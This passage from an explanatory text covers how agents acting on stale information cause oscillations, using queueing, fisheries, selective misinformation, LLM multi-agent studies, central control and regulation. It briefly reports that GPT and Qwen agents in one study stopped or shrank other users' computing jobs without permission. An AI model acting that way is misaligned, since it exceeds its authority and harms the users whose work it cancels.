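A weaker response also makes the group more stable, but it corrects less of any lasting disturbance. Suppose a fault permanently raises the chance of choosing resource 1 by 10 percentage points. If the response strength is s, the group settles u points from its old fixed point, where u = 10 − su, so u = 10/(1 + s). With s = 3.4, an error of 2.3 points remains. With s = 0.7, no delay can cause lasting oscillation, but the remaining error is 5.9 points.

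### Weighting a report by its age

A response that is always weak makes poor use of fresh reports. Dahlin (1998), in *Interpreting Stale Load Information*, made the response depend on the report's age. In the version for periodic reports, each client estimates how many jobs will arrive before the next report. It then calculates the share of those jobs each server should receive to make all the queues equal by then, and chooses a server at random, using the shares as probabilities.

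For example, suppose a report shows 2 jobs waiting at server A, 4 at B and 12 at C, and the servers work at the same speed.

| Jobs expected before the next report | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 30 | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| 300 | 35% | 34% | 31% |

Clients make full use of the differences in the report when few jobs will arrive, but choose almost at random when many will, because the differences then hardly matter. The two-choices rule, by contrast, depends on which queue is shorter but not on how much shorter it is.

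In Dahlin's simulations, this method matched the most aggressive rules when information was fresh and outperformed existing rules by up to 60% when it was moderately old. It still did much better than random choice when information was somewhat older, and avoided very bad results when it was extremely old.

The drawback is that clients have to know the report's age and the job arrival rate. If they expect 4 jobs in the example above and 30 arrive, server A ends up with 24 or 25 jobs and the other two with about 12 each. Dahlin accepts that wrong estimates can cause poor performance, but points out that simpler rules also depend on an assumption about age, namely that every report is fresh.

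### Forecasting the present from the past

Agents can estimate what has changed since an old report instead of giving the report less weight. *Resource-harvester cycles caused by delayed knowledge of the harvested population state* (Adamson and Hilker, 2020) tests this in a model of a wild population, such as a fish stock, that anyone may harvest. Harvesters increase their effort when they expect a profit and reduce it when they expect a loss, but they learn the size of the stock one or more seasons late. Real fisheries typically act on data at least two years old, according to a report the paper cites.

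The harvesters extend the latest known trend in a straight line:

estimated stock = latest known stock + h × (latest known stock − stock one season earlier),

where h is the number of seasons they look beyond their data. If the last two known figures are 54 and 50, and h = 3, they estimate 38.

For a stock that could grow by about 10% a season, harvesting settled down when information was current. With a delay of one season and no forecasting, the stock went through large cycles and repeatedly came close to exhaustion. Forecasting one season beyond the data ended these cycles. In a similar case with slightly higher harvesting costs, any forecast horizon h from just over one season to about ten ended the cycles. With a delay of three seasons, h had to be almost three. With a delay of four, no value of h ended the cycles, although forecasting kept the stock from falling as low. For a stock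 that could grow by about 170% a season, forecasting could not prevent cycles even at a delay of two seasons.

Yet in the earlier two-resource example, straight-line forecasting halved the critical delay. The effect of forecasting depends on how long a trend lasts relative to the delay. The harvesting cycles are much longer than the one-season delay, so the reported trend usually still holds when harvesters act on it. When agents choose between two resources, swings near the critical delay last only two to four times as long as the delay, so the trend may already have reversed when agents act on it. If it has, all the agents who extend it make the same mistake at once.

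As in the El Farol bar problem, more elaborate reasoning may not help if everyone uses it. *Emergent coordination in temporal partitioning congestion games* (Cohen and Perez, 2024) studies people who have to spread their use of a limited resource over time, and describes how reasoning about other people's reasoning can trap the whole group in oscillation.

Forecasts require monitoring, and harvesters benefit from monitoring whether or not they help pay for it. Adamson and Hilker therefore call monitoring a public good that individuals have little reason to fund. They also warn that forecasts might make overuse worse, because harvesters who foresee a decline may rush to take what is left before others do. Their model does not include this competition.

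### Adding the trend to the announcement

An operator can also forecast for everyone. In *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (Novitzky, Pender and colleagues, 2019), customers see each queue's length plus δ times its rate of change, which projects the length δ units of time ahead. The table gives the critical delay from the paper's formula for two queues with ten arrivals per unit of time and a service rate of 1, as in the earlier queue example.

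| Weight δ on the trend | Critical delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 or more | None, as the queues are unstable at any delay |

The best weight is just under 0.08. Novitzky and colleagues show an example in which the queues settled with δ = 0.08 but kept oscillating at the same delay with δ = 0. Even the best weight raises the critical delay by only about 12%, and it projects the queues ahead by much less than the age of the information. By the same formula, projecting them across the whole delay would reduce the critical delay to about 0.19.

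The right weight also depends on how busy the system is. If the arrival rate doubles, a weight of 0.08 lowers the critical delay from 0.17 to 0.15, so an announcement that normally stabilises the queues can destabilise them when the system is busy. Too much weight on the trend can also destabilise queues whose customers respond so weakly that no delay would otherwise cause oscillation.

### Reports that are wrong on purpose

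All these methods try to help agents choose better. Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam, in *Efficiency through disinformation*, considered making their information worse. In their model, clients send requests to whichever of two servers had the shorter queue τ units of time ago, and each server processes one request per unit of time. The difference between the queues swings between −2τ and 2τ. If each client has a probability p of receiving the wrong answer about which queue is shorter, some requests offset the others, and the largest difference falls to

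2τ(1 − 2p).

With τ = 5, the largest difference is 10 requests when all reports are true and 5 when a quarter of them are false.

In this model, the servers lose capacity only when the swings are large enough to empty a queue, so reducing smaller swings does not get more work done. With 100 clients and a delay of 100, empty queues would reduce the servers' combined output from 2 requests per unit of time to 1.5. The false reports also add random variation, which can outweigh the benefit when the swings involve only a few requests.

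False reports also make the group slower to adapt. Suppose 20% of clients always use server A. At least 62.5% of the other clients (50 out of every 80) then have to use B to keep the queues balanced. If more than 37.5% of reports are false, too few clients will go to B even when its queue is shorter.

Servers can get the same effect by refusing requests at random. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam propose this selective rejection in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*. If each server refuses a third of requests and the clients then try the other server, a quarter of requests end up at the server they did not try first, just as when a quarter of reports are false. But each request then takes 1.5 attempts on average. Metzler and colleagues found that refusing more requests when the queue is longer reduces large swings more effectively. To set the rate, however, the operator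 has to know roughly how many clients there are.

Clients may stop trusting the reports if some are false. The model assumes that clients never change their rules, but real ones could ask three times and follow the majority. If a quarter of the answers are false and the errors are independent, this reduces each client's chance of being misled from 25% to 16%, and the swings grow back from half to 69% of their original size. Clients who discover the deception may also ignore a true warning that a server has failed.

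Operators can spread agents out without lying, for example by giving them private random numbers or openly recommending a server at random. But a selfish client has little reason to follow a recommendation it knows is random, whereas a client that believes a false report thinks it is choosing the faster server. Openly refusing requests at random avoids this problem because it requires neither deception nor the client's consent. However, it causes retries, which can keep an overloaded service from recovering.

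### What language-model agents see and say

Showing agents what others have done can make their choices more alike. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested when this helps. Ten identical LLM agents played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent knew its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then let some agents see particular agents' past choices through 0 to 90 one-way links. With 90 links, every agent could see all the others' choices.

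More links between agents tended to help, or made no difference, in three games where following the others generally served the group: a search for the best option and two games that rewarded agreement. More links tended to hurt in a version of the El Farol problem and in two games where agents could benefit from a common fund without contributing. In the simpler of the two fund games, the group did best when agents saw nothing about each other, because agents who could see others mostly copied low contributions.

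In the other fund game, contributions had no value unless their total reached a threshold. The group scored 3,628 with no links, 3,057 with 40, 3,572 with 70 and 2,793 with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also helped agents coordinate to reach the threshold.

The arrangement of the links mattered in the three games where visibility could do harm, but made little or no difference in the other three. In the first three, the worst arrangement of 40 links was two tightly connected halves joined by a narrow bridge. Groups linked this way scored 13–33% lower than groups with the best arrangement.

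The pattern is plausible but rests on limited evidence. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only one of the games involved crowding. The statistical test compared three games with three others, so even a perfect separation between the two groups would occur by chance one time in 20. The same information can also help at one time and harm at another, as request counts did in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiments.

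Agents can also tell each other what they plan to do. Such messages are called *cheap talk* when they don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents played four simple games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging a one-sentence message before each choice. The researchers used four small models and described each game in six settings, such as business or teamwork. On average, agents changed their choice between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made choices significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

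Most of the improvement came from two models that had switched options almost every round. In one game, the first option was always better, whatever the partner did, yet both agents switched every round in 591 of 600 pairs running on Qwen. An agent choosing by coin toss would switch only half the time, so this was not random. As Lorè and colleagues note, strict alternation is perfectly predictable. The messages therefore made the agents steadier without necessarily making them easier to predict.

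Average payoffs also rose in all four games. However, steady behaviour is not always good, as with the groups of drivers who avoided the quieter road day after day. The experiment involved only pairs, so it cannot show whether messages would help a large group share a crowded resource.

### One agent for everyone or one each

If agents struggle to coordinate, their users could share a single agent instead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own. It tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users competed for a limited resource. The table shows results for two of the models, as percentages of the best possible value. For the clinic, the figures are instead the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

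| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, one agent for all | Claude Opus 5, one each | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to merge code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% and 2%. In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or made bookings, and one user had a special request, such as only a side dish. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams.

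Late information explains part of this last gap. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But in only 47–67% of these runs was the request in that agent's working text when it acted. When the request was missing, the agent met it much less often. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of the cases with Opus and 62% with Sonnet, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the cases without the check. Letting only a designated lead agent place the order did no better than a simple rerun.

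Other failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and this problem grew with team size. The share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a group could do well while individual users were harmed.

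Teams of separate agents can outperform a single agent. In the clinic, teams were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised their success rate to 95.3% with Opus and 91.8% with Sonnet, both higher than the single agent's. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight also outperformed the single agent after a lead agent was added to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the single agent received every user's request directly, while agents in teams had to pass information on.

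### A central controller also sees old data

A central controller could in principle prevent crowding by assigning every job itself, but it cannot escape delay. Suppose a controller sees the loads on two servers as they were 2 seconds ago, and shifts work from the busier one at a rate of k times the reported imbalance per second. The imbalance x then follows

x′ = −k x(t − 2).

When the delay τ is 2 seconds, kτ stays below π/2 only if k is below π/4, or about 0.79 per second. Above this rate, the swings grow. To avoid overshooting at all, k has to be no more than 1/(eτ), or about 0.18 per second.

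The same limit applies to the combined response of separate agents. If each of a hundred agents removes 1% of the reported imbalance per second, their combined rate is 100% per second, which is too fast even though each agent responds slowly. A central controller can set the combined rate directly.

A controller also has a record of what it has already ordered. If a report shows 60 jobs on A and 40 on B, it can move ten jobs and then ignore the old figures that still arrive for the next two seconds. Control engineers call a formal version of this method a Smith predictor. It allows faster correction if the controller has an accurate model of the delay and of how the servers respond. Separate agents cannot do the same without information about what the others have done.

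No such method can detect an outside disturbance before it appears in the data. If an extra 100 jobs a second start arriving at server A, 200 will have arrived before a controller with a 2-second delay can react, so the system needs enough spare capacity to hold them. Collecting reports from the whole system and sending out instructions may also take longer than letting each agent act on what it can see nearby. A controller with a half-second delay can safely correct four times as fast as one with a 2-second delay.

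Central management can even cause oscillation. Adamson and Hilker cite a model in which fisheries managers set catches using forecasts based on data one season old. The management procedure itself made the catches swing widely.

### When agents have different owners

A company that owns every agent can slow them down, weaken their responses or make them use a rule that weights information by its age. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody can impose such a rule on all of them, and each owner may gain by breaking it. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, some of the tasks that went straight to the shortest queue gained in this way.

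Different owners may also choose rules that work only if every agent follows the same ones. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules require drivers to move to opposite sides. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Variety helps when agents need to spread between servers, but here they needed to follow the same rule.

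The operator of a shared resource can still decide what to report, what to charge and which requests to accept. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could also limit how many agents interact in the most important systems, either directly or through something like congestion pricing. A price gives selfish agents a reason to spread out, but it too depends on measurements. If a road charge is based on traffic from ten minutes ago, a steeper charge makes drivers respond more strongly to old information and could start the swings it was meant to prevent.

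Regulators could also require a pause, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system crosses a set threshold, much as the exchange paused trading during the flash crash. A pause interrupts the feedback without anyone having to know each agent's rules. It also stops useful activity, and may cause another surge if all the agents restart at once. Hammond and colleagues also propose limiting the size and frequency of learning updates, controlling whether different models update at the same time, and keeping public records of which systems rely on the same models or data.

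Such measures need someone with the authority to enforce them. The agents, their developers and the people they affect may be in different countries, and companies may be reluctant to test their agents together if this reveals commercial secrets. Courts may struggle to assign blame. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent's developer and user may both avoid liability for harm that neither intended nor could reasonably have expected. Even when each agent has a clearly responsible owner, a court would still have to divide responsibility among the owners. Agents built on openly available models may be especially hard to restrict once people are using them.
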